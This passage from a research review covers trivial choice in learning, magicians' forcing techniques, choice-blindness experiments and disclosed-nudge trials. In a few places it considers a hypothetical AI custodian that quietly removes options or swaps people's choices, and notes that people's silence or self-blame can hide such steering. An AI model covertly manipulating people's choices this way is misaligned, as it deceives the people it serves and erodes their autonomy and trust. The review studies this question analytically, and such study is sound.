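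Lewthwaite and colleagues (2015) tried to exclude that explanation with choices that carried no useful information. Learners chose, for example, the colour of the golf balls they would putt, which painting to hang on the wall, or what to do after the final test. Yoked learners got the same things without choosing. A day later, the choosers did better at putting in one experiment and at balancing in another. McKay and colleagues calculated that both differences were about one standard deviation, which is remarkably large for such trivial choices. But only 24 people took part in the first experiment and 30 in the second.

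McKay and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on learners' choices of all kinds, with 2,061 participants. Each experiment tested people at least a day after practice, to separate lasting learning from a temporary boost. People given choices did better by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.54 in published experiments and practically zero in unpublished ones, most of them student theses.

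Selective publication can produce this pattern even if choice has no effect. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only when it finds a large difference, so if researchers and journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be too high. McKay and colleagues estimated that a non-significant result was only 6% as likely as a significant one to reach the public record. Allowing for this, they estimated the true effect at 0.11. Two other correction methods gave 0.05 and 0.04, neither significantly different from zero.

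Learners who chose something useful, such as when to get feedback, did not clearly gain more than those who chose something incidental, such as a colour. The largest experiment in the analysis that offered only incidental choices had 68 participants and a plan registered in advance. Its choosers did slightly worse than the others (−0.14). When McKay and colleagues combined it with three other preregistered experiments on learners' choices, the average effect was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.21.

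It was unclear which correction to trust, so McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, combined 36 statistical models with different assumptions about how results go missing, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. Their estimate was 0.034, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.248. They also estimated that the average experiment had a 6% chance of producing a significant result, barely more than the 5% expected from chance alone, yet 48% of the experiments had reported one.

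McKay and colleagues add that this does not prove that choice has no effect on learning. A true effect of 0.11 would take about 2,600 participants to detect reliably, and half the experiments had 36 or fewer. But such a small effect would be of little use to a golf coach, and the original experiments are no longer good evidence that it exists.

These corrections apply to skill at throwing and putting, and people may enjoy choosing a ball without playing any better. But the research on motivation has some of the same weaknesses. The samples in Patall and colleagues' meta-analysis ranged from 19 to 186 people, and published studies found twice the effect of unpublished ones (0.41 against 0.20). They corrected for missing studies with *trim and fill*, a method that adds imaginary results until the spread of findings looks symmetrical, which reduced the average effect from 0.30 to between 0.21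 and 0.24. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues point out that trim and fill removes only a little of the bias, so the true effect may be smaller still. However, the unpublished motivation studies still found an effect, while the unpublished studies of motor learning did not.

More recent meta-analyses pool studies of broader kinds of teaching. Patzak and Zhang (2025) examined how teachers support autonomy and provide structure, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined school programmes based on self-determination theory. A teacher who supports autonomy also listens and gives reasons, so the success of such teaching cannot show what a choice of pen contributes.

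### Choices that last longer than a session

Most of these experiments lasted one session or a few, and participants had agreed to take part. The trivial choice was added to their usual decisions, whereas a custodian's wards would have trivial choices in place of some important ones. Someone who enjoys choosing the music in an aerobics class might not be content to choose little else. The nursing-home studies of control are closer to the wards' situation because they lasted longer and took place where people lived.

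A classroom trial by Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010), *The Effectiveness and Relative Importance of Choice in the Classroom*, also lasted longer than a single session. Students within each class were randomly assigned either to choose between homework assignments for a whole teaching unit or to have an assignment chosen for them, and the two groups swapped for the next unit. When students could choose, they were more interested in their homework, felt more competent at it and scored higher on the unit test. Their choices decided what work they did, and no group could choose only trivial details, such as the colour of a pen. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving people real control than for giving them trivial control.

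## Experiments in which the choice was steered or its result swapped

Psychologists have borrowed tricks such as the magician's force, which secretly controls what a person picks or receives, because they make it possible to study the feeling of free choice separately from actual freedom. Most people in these experiments still feel free. It is harder to tell how many notice that something is wrong. The best-known experiments suggested that very few people notice when they receive something they did not pick, but newer evidence suggests that many notice and say nothing.

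### Steering a spectator toward one card

*The Magician's Choice* (Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, 2021) divides magicians' forces into two kinds. A *decision force* makes a spectator more likely to pick a particular card. She can still pick another, so the magician needs a backup plan. An *outcome force* does not influence her pick but makes every possible pick lead to the same card.

*Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013) tested two decision forces on 31 people whom a professional magician approached in a shopping mall. In the *classic force*, he held out the deck and timed his hands so that the card he wanted reached the spectator's fingers just as she took one. In the *visual force*, he flicked through the deck in front of her, let one card show slightly longer than the rest, and asked her to pick one in her mind. The classic force worked on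 17 people and the visual force on 14. When a force failed, the magician produced the chosen card by sleight of hand, so the trick seemed to work every time.

After each trick, the magician asked how free the choice had felt. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), people gave an average of 0.14 when the force had worked and 0.11 when it had not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ratings were also similar when people named any card or number they liked. The magician had not warmed up his audience or singled out suggestible people, as performers usually do, and success rates can be far higher. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) reports that Olson and colleagues found that 98% of people chose the card a magician let them see for longest.

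In the laboratory, Shalom's team showed 20 people films of a magician flicking through a deck. In 21% of trials, people chose the card that was visible longest, about ten times the rate expected by chance. This time they sensed some of the pressure, and rated the choices he had influenced as somewhat less free. Increasing the time the card was visible from 120 to 200 milliseconds made people much more likely to choose it but didn't make them feel forced. Above 200 milliseconds, they chose it even more often, but they also reported that the magician had forced it on them. Seven of the 20 could tell fairly accurately which of their choices he had influenced, and five could hardly tell at all.

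People who watched the films gave an average rating of 0.46, while spectators in the mall gave 0.13. Shalom and colleagues think people trust their own actions more in an ordinary human encounter. Politeness may also explain some of the difference, since the spectators in the mall would have had to tell the magician to his face that he had manipulated them.

Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) found in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* that attention can weaken a decision force, the Position Force. In two experiments with 100 people each, the experimenter laid four cards face down in a row and noted which one each person pushed toward her. Overall, 52% pushed the third card from their left, the easiest to reach with the right hand, compared with the 25% expected by chance. People who took this card felt as free as those who took another. They also underestimated how predictable they were.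 In the first experiment, they guessed that 40% of people would take the same card, but 55% did.

The experimenter told half the participants to "push a card" and the other half to choose a card and then push it. In the second experiment, telling participants to choose reminded them that they were making a decision, and cut the share who took the target card from 60% to 36%. It also made them feel freer, though not in the first experiment. Those who avoided the target often said they had first thought of taking it but changed their minds. So the Position Force works largely because people do not treat pushing a card as a decision.

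### Making every choice lead to the same result

Equivoque, or "the magician's choice", is an outcome force that works in full view. Suppose four cards lie in a row and the magician wants the spectator to end up with the third from her left. He asks her to touch two cards. If the third card is one of them, he treats touching as choosing and takes away the other two. If it is not, he treats touching as discarding and takes away the two she touched. Either way, the third card and one other remain. He then asks her to touch one card and applies the same rule.

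| First touch | The magician removes | Second touch | The magician removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair with the third card in it | The untouched pair | The third card | The untouched card |
| A pair with the third card in it | The untouched pair | The other card | The touched card |
| A pair without the third card | The touched pair | The third card | The untouched card |
| A pair without the third card | The touched pair | The other card | The touched card |

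Every row ends with the third card alone on the table. In the second and third rows, the magician contradicts himself, because touching a card means one thing in the first round and the opposite in the second. The trick depends on his saying "touch" rather than "choose". *Would you be impressed*, a paper on applying magicians' principles to chatbots, describes a similar question that leaves the red cards in play whichever answer the spectator gives: "Which color is safe: red or black?" If she answers "red", the red cards are safe from being thrown away, and if she answers "black", the black cards are safe from being picked.

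Pailhès and her co-workers tried equivoque on 101 people in a university cafeteria and analysed the answers of 97. None of the participants worked out the trick. On scales from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 80 for how free they had felt to touch the cards they wanted, and 53 for how much impact their choices had had on the card they ended up with. The first answer was accurate, since they could touch any card, but the second should have been zero because their choices had no effect on the final card.

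A rating of 53 is only moderate, though, and participants sensibly explained that with four cards on the table, they could never have ended up with any of the other 48. Even 53 may overstate what the trick achieved. In a later experiment, researchers offered 84 people four holiday destinations and always gave them Paris. They used equivoque on 40 people. They told the other 44 at the outset that they would get Paris, then had them touch destinations anyway. Felt impact averaged 62 with equivoque, but it still averaged 44, nearly half the scale, among the people who had been told the outcome.

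Eleven of the 44 had forgotten the announcement, and a written prediction that they would choose Paris astonished them. These 11 agreed more strongly than people in the equivoque group that they had chosen the destination themselves. When the researchers left them out, the gap between the two groups grew, so equivoque does add to the sense of having chosen. But the ratings mean little without a comparison group, and the first experiment had none. The illusion also did not make people like the result more. They rated Paris at 68 after equivoque and 72 after the open announcement, and the difference was not significant.

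The magician's self-contradictions had little effect on felt impact in any of the experiments. In the first two, people even felt freest when the experimenter kept their first choice and discarded their second, and the researchers could not explain why. Only the holiday experiment found a negative effect. People whose choices she handled inconsistently agreed much less that they had chosen the destination than people whose choices she handled consistently (45 against 75). However, the consistent group included everyone who had touched Paris both times, and some of them probably wanted to go there.

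Magicians advise against repeating a trick, because the audience may see through it. To test this, Pailhès and colleagues performed an equivoque trick three times in a row for 50 people, always ending with the card in the third position. Felt impact stayed at about 54, and nobody could explain the trick. Felt freedom declined, even though people were equally free to touch any card each time. The researchers suggest that participants sensed something outside their control but could not identify it.

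The Criss-Cross Force gave similar results. The magician starts with the card he wants the spectator to take on top of the deck. She lifts off as many cards as she likes and puts them on the table, and he lays the rest of the deck across them, as if to mark where she cut. After a short distraction, he lifts the upper pile and tells her to take "her" card from the top of the lower one, which is the card that started on top of the deck.

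Pailhès and Kuhn did this with 30 people. For another 30, the experimenter reversed the piles so that they actually got the card they had cut to. The two groups felt equally in control, averaging 47 out of 100 overall, and only two people in the first group realised that their cut had not mattered. Magicians had told the researchers that the trick depends above all on the delay and the distraction, but in a further experiment with 90 people, misdirection played no part in its success.

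The group with real control, whose cut determined which card they got, still rated their control only about halfway up the scale. Perhaps they recognised that nobody can aim for a particular card in a face-down deck. The trick therefore hides the loss of very little control. A harder test would be to take away control that people could actually use, such as the choice between two jobs they knew well.

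People can also feel more or less free when their actual freedom is the same. Wincza and Kuhn (2025), in *Challenging Magicians’ Intuitive Insights*, had a magician perform a card trick for 134 people in small groups. In some groups a spectator drew a card by hand, and in others a spectator named one aloud. Both choices were entirely free. Magicians expect naming a card to feel freer because it is hard to see how anyone could interfere with it, but participants rated drawing one as freer.

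### Swapping what people chose

A spectator in the equivoque never quite makes a choice that the result could contradict, because nobody has told her what touching a card means. In experiments on choice blindness, people make a definite choice and then receive the opposite. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

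Participants reported only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They reported slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose, but still no more than 27%, even when the faces looked quite different. Across the whole experiment, participants were no better at catching swaps between dissimilar faces than swaps between similar ones.

Participants also justified choices they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair, after choosing a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, for instance saying they had picked a woman for her smile while looking at a solemn face. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices.

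People might notice a swap and not mention it, so after the experiment the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then described the swaps and asked whether participants had noticed anything like that. Those who said yes could pick out the faces they suspected. Even with doubtful signs of detection included, participants had noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

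Later experiments tested opinions instead of faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse some of participants' answers to moral questions on a paper survey. They report that 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and that many then argued for the opposite of what they had just said. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that participants corrected only 12% of altered answers to political questions in an experiment with a similar paper trick, but 41% in a second experiment with a different procedure. One explanation it offers is that people are used to computers malfunctioning but find it almost unthinkable that a paper form could rewrite itself.

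Other studies have also found detection rates of around 40%. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people each faced three altered ratings and detected 35% of the first ones and 47% of the third. In the Argentine experiment described in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 56 people had to justify some of their answers to political questions, and they detected 53 of the 131 altered answers among these. When they noticed that an answer was wrong, they thought they had made a mistake, and none suspected a trick. Nobody who had started with a preference for a presidential candidate switched to another, so accepting an altered answer need not change a person's vote.

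### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up, which the experimenters did not ask them to do. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much people notice without reporting it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. In the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the earlier studies. Each person made 30 choices, and in eight of them the computer later displayed the rejected picture as if the person had chosen it. The picture stayed on screen for five seconds before the person had to explain the choice aloud, which gave people plenty of time to notice the swap.

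The researchers checked in two ways whether participants had noticed swaps without reporting them. An eye tracker recorded participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that some pictures had been swapped, gave them a sheet with every pair, and asked them to mark the swaps.

| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
|---|---|---|
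| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Called out at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Marked correctly afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Neither called out nor marked | 7% | 26% |
| Marked afterwards, out of those not called out | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

By the usual standard of choice blindness research, participants in the first experiment missed almost half the swaps, but they later marked 83% of the ones they had not mentioned. They wrongly marked fewer than one pair each on average, so they were not marking pairs at random. Ten people never mentioned any swap, yet afterwards they identified an average of 6.7 out of eight. Across both experiments, Grassi's team estimates that people had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report.

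Hindsight might explain some of this. A person who learns about the swaps, then sees a pair again and clearly prefers the harbour to the forest, may conclude that the forest she remembers explaining was a swap. But 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment, and about half in the face experiment, had already mentioned the swaps when the experimenter asked whether anything had struck them, before revealing what the study was about. People also forgot swaps they had noticed. In the face experiment, they marked only 53% of the swaps they had called out themselves, so the marking test probably missed some of the unreported detections there.

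The pupil measurements support the same conclusion. People's pupils were wider when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw the one they had chosen, whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers could use pupil size to tell swapped from genuine pictures with 61% to 66% accuracy, but not to predict which swaps a person would report. This is weaker evidence than the marking test, because a wide pupil does not prove that a person knew what had surprised her. An earlier team that found the same widening attributed it to mental effort and concluded that people were unaware of the swaps. Swaps that people neither reported nor marked would help to settle this, but they were rare in the first experiment, and the two experiments gave different results. For these swaps, pupils reliably widened with the faces but not with the photographs.

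Participants had ordinary reasons for not reporting swaps. Of the ten who never reported one, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Most of those who reported only some swaps thought at first that they had pressed the wrong key. Others suspected a computer fault. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, then calmly explained choices they had never made.

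In the face experiment, the odds that a participant would call out a swap were about a quarter as high when the two faces were similarly attractive as when they were clearly unequal, and people also remembered those swaps less well. With the colour photographs, similar ratings for beauty made no reliable difference. But the photographs differed in many other ways, and people later identified nearly twice as large a share of the swapped photographs as of the swapped faces. People also reported more swaps when they had felt sure of their choice. A chance to win a voucher did not make them more vigilant, though they were already highly motivated. Grassi's team cites other studies in which people easily caught swaps that meant something to them. For example, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps.

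These results do not show that participants in the 2005 study noticed most of the swaps without saying so. Johansson's interviews found few unreported detections, and a sleight of hand with real photographs may convince people that they have misremembered in a way that a computer display might not. Grassi and his co-authors accept that their findings may not fully apply to such tricks, but they point out that unfamiliar faces are easy to forget and that it is awkward to tell an experimenter that he has just deceived you. The true rate of detection in 2005 was probably above 13%, but nobody can now say by how much.

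People's silence is therefore weak evidence that they have not noticed their choices being managed. In the photograph experiment, only ten of the 41 participants spoke up at the first swap, but 31 later identified it. An institution that relied on complaints would have missed two thirds of the people who had probably noticed. The participants also had little to lose by complaining, but people who depend on an institution for their home or safety might have far more.

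The research on forcing is less vulnerable to this problem because the experimenters asked people directly how free they felt and whether they knew how the trick worked. Spectators have no obvious reason, other than politeness, to hide that they have seen through a card trick. The finding that few people understand outcome forces therefore seems reliable, at least for choices of cards and imaginary holidays.

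People can also notice that a result is wrong without discovering that somebody arranged it. The Argentine voters blamed themselves, as did many of Grassi and colleagues' participants. Self-blame protects whoever made the swap, but it becomes a less believable explanation each time. With the photographs, the odds that a participant would speak up nearly doubled from one swap to the next. At the sixth, one participant told the experimenter that they had wondered before whether the mistake was their own, but "this time I'm very sure". Equivoque avoids this problem because the spectator never has a clear choice to compare with what she gets. An AI custodian that quietly removed options in advance would avoid it too, but one that let people choose and then gave them something else would have to explain away a growing number of mistakes that they remembered not making.

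## Trials of disclosed nudges: whether they still change choices

Telling people in advance that someone is steering their choice leaves them nothing to discover later, but the steering may then stop working. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) conjectured that techniques such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". If a school cafeteria rearranges its food so that pupils eat better, telling them why may make the new layout less effective. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) recount in *Warning* that a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered this problem in 2011. The committee thought that telling people directly would be most ethical, but settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller disclosure might make them less effective.

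Researchers have since tested the conjecture in dozens of experiments. They usually show one group a nudge and another group the same nudge with a message about it. In most trials, the message did not detectably change what people chose. This is fairly good evidence that such a message seldom stops a nudge from working, but weaker evidence that nudges work on people who understand they are being nudged, because many participants did not take in the message.

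### What a default does to the person choosing

Most of the trials used defaults, and how a notice should affect a default depends on why the default works. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists seven possible mechanisms, three of which lead to different predictions.

Defaults work partly through inertia. Changing a preselected option takes effort, so people put it off or never get round to it. A notice disclosing the default does not reduce that effort, which suggests that the default should still affect choices. However, the notice may make people think about a decision they would otherwise have let pass, which would weaken the default's effect.

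A default can also work as an implied recommendation. An employee enrolled in a pension scheme by default may infer that her employer thinks it is a good one. A notice disclosing the default makes that recommendation explicit, which should strengthen the default's effect if she trusts her employer and weaken it if she suspects the employer is serving its own interests.

A default can also act as a reference point. People compare the other options with the one already selected, and think mainly of reasons to keep it. They can know about this habit without knowing how to stop it, so disclosing the default should not change its effect.

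Reactance would push people away from the default in every case. A trial in which disclosure makes no difference is therefore hard to interpret, because the notice may have affected nobody, or it may have encouraged some people and annoyed others, so that the effects cancelled out.

### Defaults that survived a notice

Loewenstein and colleagues studied a serious, though hypothetical, decision. More than 750 Carnegie Mellon University graduates and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average, filled in an advance directive, a form on which people record the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. On some copies the researchers had already ticked the answers that would prolong life, and on others the answers that put comfort first. Some participants learned about the ticks before they started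 and the rest only after they had finished.

Among people who got no warning, an average of 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people who got a warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was about two fifths smaller with a warning, and only one of the five treatments, dialysis, still showed a statistically significant difference on its own. The researchers nevertheless concluded that policymakers could disclose defaults with little loss, and later papers often cite the experiment as a case where disclosure had no effect.

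Most of the shrinkage came from people whose forms had prolonging life as the default. Fewer people probably wanted this default, since more than three quarters of every group chose comfort when asked about their general goal. The warning may have mainly helped people reject a default that conflicted with their wishes, though the researchers did not test this.

The warning mentioned that other participants had received the opposite default, so the part of the effect that remained cannot be explained by people reasonably taking the ticked answers as advice. Effort may have contributed, because changing an answer meant ticking a different box and initialing it. But some of the difference carried over to a second form with nothing ticked, where keeping an answer took as much work as changing it.

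Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar attribute the resilience of defaults to their role as a reference point. They ran seven experiments for *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016) and summarise some of them in *Managing Defaults*. In one, they offered people hot chocolate, either with or without whipped cream by default. Some people saw a sign explaining that most people take the default and that the researchers had left out the cream to encourage a healthier drink. Most people took the default whether or not they had seen a sign. The researchers write in The Conversation that this was true even when the sign said the aim was to get people to have the more indulgent drink.

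In another experiment, the researchers asked people to list reasons for preferring the default or its alternative before they chose. This did weaken the default, as the reference-point explanation predicts. Similarly, Pailhès and Kuhn found that the Position Force worked less well when the experimenter reminded people that they were making a decision. In both cases, thinking about the choice itself seems to have protected people from the influence.

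A notice can be honest and still offer little protection. If people keep a harmful default as readily after reading about it as before, the notice has mostly eased the conscience of whoever set the default. De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a person may find a nudge easy to resist even if she could not easily become aware of how it works. On their view, knowing about a nudge is at best weakly connected to being able to resist it.

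In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would donate to a fund that buys carbon emission permits and retires them, so that no company can use them. Students in one group typed an amount. The others saw a button for giving €8 and had to press a second button to give a different amount.

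| Group | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 |
|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 0% |
| Default without a notice | €3.24 | 19.6% |
| Notice that the default might influence the decision | €2.49 | 7.0% |
| Notice that the default was meant to encourage higher gifts | €2.92 | 15.4% |
| Notice of both | €2.85 | 17.1% |

The researchers had predicted that mentioning the influence would provoke reactance, and that mentioning the purpose would draw attention to the good cause. Gifts were lowest when the notice mentioned only the influence, but chance could explain all the differences between the four groups with a default. The notices made no detectable difference to how threatened or angry students felt, and students generally prone to reactance did not respond to the notices differently from other students.

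With only about 40 students in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in the default's effect. The default raised the average gift by €1.57 without a notice and by €0.82 with the notice about influence, and the smaller increase was not reliably different from zero. The result is compatible with the notice leaving the default's effect unchanged and also with the notice halving it.

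### When a notice strengthens or weakens a default

Disclosing a default has sometimes made it more effective. In *Transparency effects on policy compliance* (2019), Paunov, Wänke and Vogel asked people to imagine that their new university had registered them for several optional courses, which they could change by handing in a paper form. In one version, the university explained that it wanted students to take these courses and had preselected them because people tend to keep defaults. Of those who read this explanation, 38% changed the courses, compared with 51% of those who read none.

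A third group imagined reading an article about defaults and working out the university's aim for themselves, and 53% of them changed the courses. They had the same information as the group that heard it from the university, so the difference depended on the university explaining the default, not just on people knowing about it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with German speakers, 65% made a change after the university's explanation, 80% after no explanation and 76% after working out the aim themselves. People who heard from the university also felt slightly less deceived, which statistically accounted for part of the effect.

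In the third experiment, volunteers made a real choice about which study to take part in, knowing only how long each would last. For some volunteers, the researchers preselected the option of 8 to 10 minutes. Without a default, 11% chose that option, compared with 27% when the default was undisclosed and 47% when a notice explained the preselection.

The implied-recommendation account fits these results well, since a frank adviser is easier to trust. It also predicts that frankness will earn less trust when it is compulsory. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, again by preselecting the length of a study. Some participants read that the researchers were explaining the default voluntarily, and others that the law required the explanation. In the first experiment, 94% kept the default after the voluntary notice and 57% after the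 compulsory one, but the voluntary notice was in larger type inside a bright frame. In the second, where both notices were equally prominent, 71% and 53% kept it. In both experiments, people who saw the compulsory notice kept the default about as often as those who saw no notice. An AI custodian that disclosed its steering might therefore gain little goodwill if people regarded the disclosure as a legal formality.

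In one experiment, a default lost about three quarters of its effect when participants were told about it. Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), in *Do nudges crowd out prosocial behavior?*, divided 1,098 participants into seven groups and gave each person an extra 50 cents to keep or share with UNICEF. With no nudge, 46% gave at least part of the money. When the researchers preselected a full donation, 62% gave something, but only 50% did when a message explained the preselection.

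The statistical evidence for this loss is weaker than its size suggests. Gråd and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would put the result at the conventional threshold of 0.05. They also tested two other nudges: telling people that about 80% of others donate, and asking them what would be morally right. Disclosure had no reliable effect on either, or on all three nudges together. The researchers suggest that explaining a default adds more because defaults are more hidden to begin with.

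The wording may have mattered as well. Their message described changing the default as a method that companies often use and that has a large effect on people's behaviour. This reads more like a warning than a recommendation, and in the climate experiment too, gifts were lowest when the notice mentioned influence without giving a purpose. But the notice from Paunov's imaginary university also explained how defaults influence people, and compliance rose. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel suspect that cost explains some of these differences. In their view, a notice helps only if people are willing to accept the default option, and giving away €8 out of €10 may have been too much. Gråd and colleagues' default gave away an even larger share, the whole bonus.

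Even with the notice, nudged people gave at least as often as people without a nudge, so there was no sign of a backlash. The nudges raised donations only among people who did not see them as an attempt to manipulate their answer. The rest gave about as often as people without a nudge. But the researchers asked about manipulation after the decision, when people who had gone along with the nudge may have been reluctant to say it had manipulated them.

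### Quick and slow deciders

Disclosing a nudge can leave the average choice unchanged even if people react to the disclosure in opposite ways. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, looked for such differences by recording how long people took to decide and how prone they were to reactance. In an online experiment, 623 adults divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and the researchers carried out every tenth decision with real money. Some participants saw a donation of the full €10 preselected. Some of these also read, in ordinary or bold type, that the preselection was there to achieve the highest possible donations. The detailed figures are in the 2023 working paper.

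Among people who decided slowly, 13% kept the default when it was undisclosed, compared with 30% of those who read the ordinary notice and 29% of those who read the bold one. Among people who decided quickly, about a quarter kept the default in each of the three groups. Reactance seemed to matter only for slow deciders, among whom more reactant people were more likely to abandon the default, with or without a notice.

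One possible reason is that quick deciders did not read the notice, so it could neither persuade nor annoy them. But the researchers could not assign people to decide slowly. Reading a notice also takes time, so the slower halves of the groups may have contained different kinds of people. The pattern is worth testing in further experiments, but it doesn't prove that reflection makes people more receptive to an open nudge.

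The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of Bovens's conjecture, because the undisclosed default had hardly any effect for a notice to remove. People gave €4.13 on average without a default and €4.27 with an undisclosed default of €10, a difference that chance could easily explain. The notices did not lower the average, which was about €4.90 in both groups that read one.

### The average over all the trials

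The meta-analysis by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues covers 117 comparisons of disclosed and undisclosed nudges, drawn from 23 publications and 15,855 people. In the 55 comparisons that concerned choices, disclosure made nudges slightly *more* effective, by 0.12 standard deviations (margin of error 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no clear effect in the other comparisons, which concerned opinions, feelings and intentions.

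The average counts against Bovens's conjecture, which predicts a negative number. It is less certain whether disclosure brings a real gain, because the methods that correct for unpublished results give very different estimates.

| Correction | Estimated effect of disclosure on choices | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| PET | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| PEESE | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
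| Three-parameter selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

Small, imprecise experiments in this literature found larger gains than big ones, which may be a sign of selective publication. PET and PEESE therefore fit a line relating each result's effect to its standard error (PET) or the square of its standard error (PEESE), and use that line to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find. Both estimates are close to zero.

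The selection model relies on statistical significance instead, like the main correction that McKay and colleagues applied to the studies of motor learning. Their correction lowered the estimate because null results were missing, whereas this one raised it because significant results seemed to be underrepresented. That is possible, because a null result was welcome in this debate as a sign that defaults could be disclosed and still work. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues also note that the selection model performs better than other methods when results vary widely, as they do here. Still, an effect of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with the more precise experiments, which found smaller gains.

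Both kinds of correction may also count differences between notices as signs of missing results. Many of the smaller experiments, with about 100 to 170 people each, came from Paunov's group, whose notices tended to raise compliance. Small experiments would then show larger gains because of the content of their notices, even if no results had been withheld. The breakdown by subject supports this explanation. The gain was 0.23 in a miscellaneous category, which includes several experiments whose notices openly asked people to help the researchers, and between 0.01 and 0.05 for choices about health, the environment and helping others. If notices differ in their effects, no correction can produce a single true effect of disclosure.

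The gain also disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. They calculated the average effect of undisclosed nudges and of disclosed nudges, each compared with no nudge, and the two averages did not differ reliably. This check leaves out many studies, and comparing two separate averages is less sensitive than comparing groups within the same experiment, so it fails to confirm the gain but does not rule it out. Unlike the main analysis, it can show whether the nudges worked in the first place, which matters because a notice cannot weaken a nudge that has no effect, as in Schütze and colleagues' experiment.

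The results also come from a narrow range of situations. Of the 117 results, 103 concern defaults. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues count only two results from the field, both from the same study of take-away food in the Netherlands, where disclosure made almost no difference (0.02). The hot chocolate experiment arguably also counts as field evidence, and Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, describes a trial at a railway station in which disclosing the placement of healthy food did not change its effect. These food trials are the closest tests so far of Bovens's cafeteria example. They do not support his conjecture, but they are limited to snacks.

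### Whether people took the notice in

Michaelsen, who has run several of these trials, agrees that notices rarely make nudges less effective. But he objects that researchers have mostly tested the effect of telling people about a nudge, while Bovens's conjecture is about people who know about it. Few studies check whether participants who were told about the nudge actually knew about it.

In several studies that checked, about half the participants or fewer could pick out the correct description of the notice from a short list. Many people also notice a default without being told about it. In one experiment with students, 71% noticed an undisclosed default, and most of those recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option when nobody mentioned it, and almost 60% did when a notice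 pointed it out. Awareness of the default therefore overlapped a great deal between participants who were told about it and those who were not.

Suppose, as a strong version of Bovens's conjecture, that a default raises the share of people choosing an option by 20 percentage points among those who have not noticed it and has no effect on those who have. If a third of people notice the default without disclosure and 60% notice it with disclosure, it will raise the overall share by about 13 points when undisclosed and 8 points when disclosed. Reliably detecting that 5-point difference would take well over a thousand people in each group, far more than most of these experiments had. A null result from a few hundred people is therefore compatible with a default that works only on people who have not noticed it.

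Other evidence makes such an extreme version unlikely. Michaelsen cites three studies in which people who were aware of the nudge seemed to choose much as others did. In the second experiment by Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, about 85% of participants noticed the default whether or not they had read an explanation, and at least 80% of those who read one correctly identified the default's purpose. More than half of all participants still chose the preselected option from the five available. However, the experiment had no group without a default. The researchers had also preselected studies of 11 to 13 minutes after promising everyone payment for 11 minutes, so many people might have chosen that length anyway.

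Michaelsen also points out that a notice itself influences choices, which makes a disclosed default a "double nudge". When Paunov's group tested a default and a message separately in 2020, the message alone changed choices, apparently by more than the default did. If a notice weakens a default but adds some persuasion, the total effect may stay the same even though Bovens was right about the default. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs four groups: one with neither, one with only the default, one with only the message, and one with both. Most of the trials lack the group that sees only the message.

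The persuasion may be particularly strong in these experiments because the researcher usually sets the default. In the most common task, accepting the default means doing unpaid work for the researcher. Some notices made the request obvious, for example with the assurance that if people complied, "we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work and sometimes their pay, so they had good reason to oblige. A citizen who reads a notice from a tax office has less reason to please its author.

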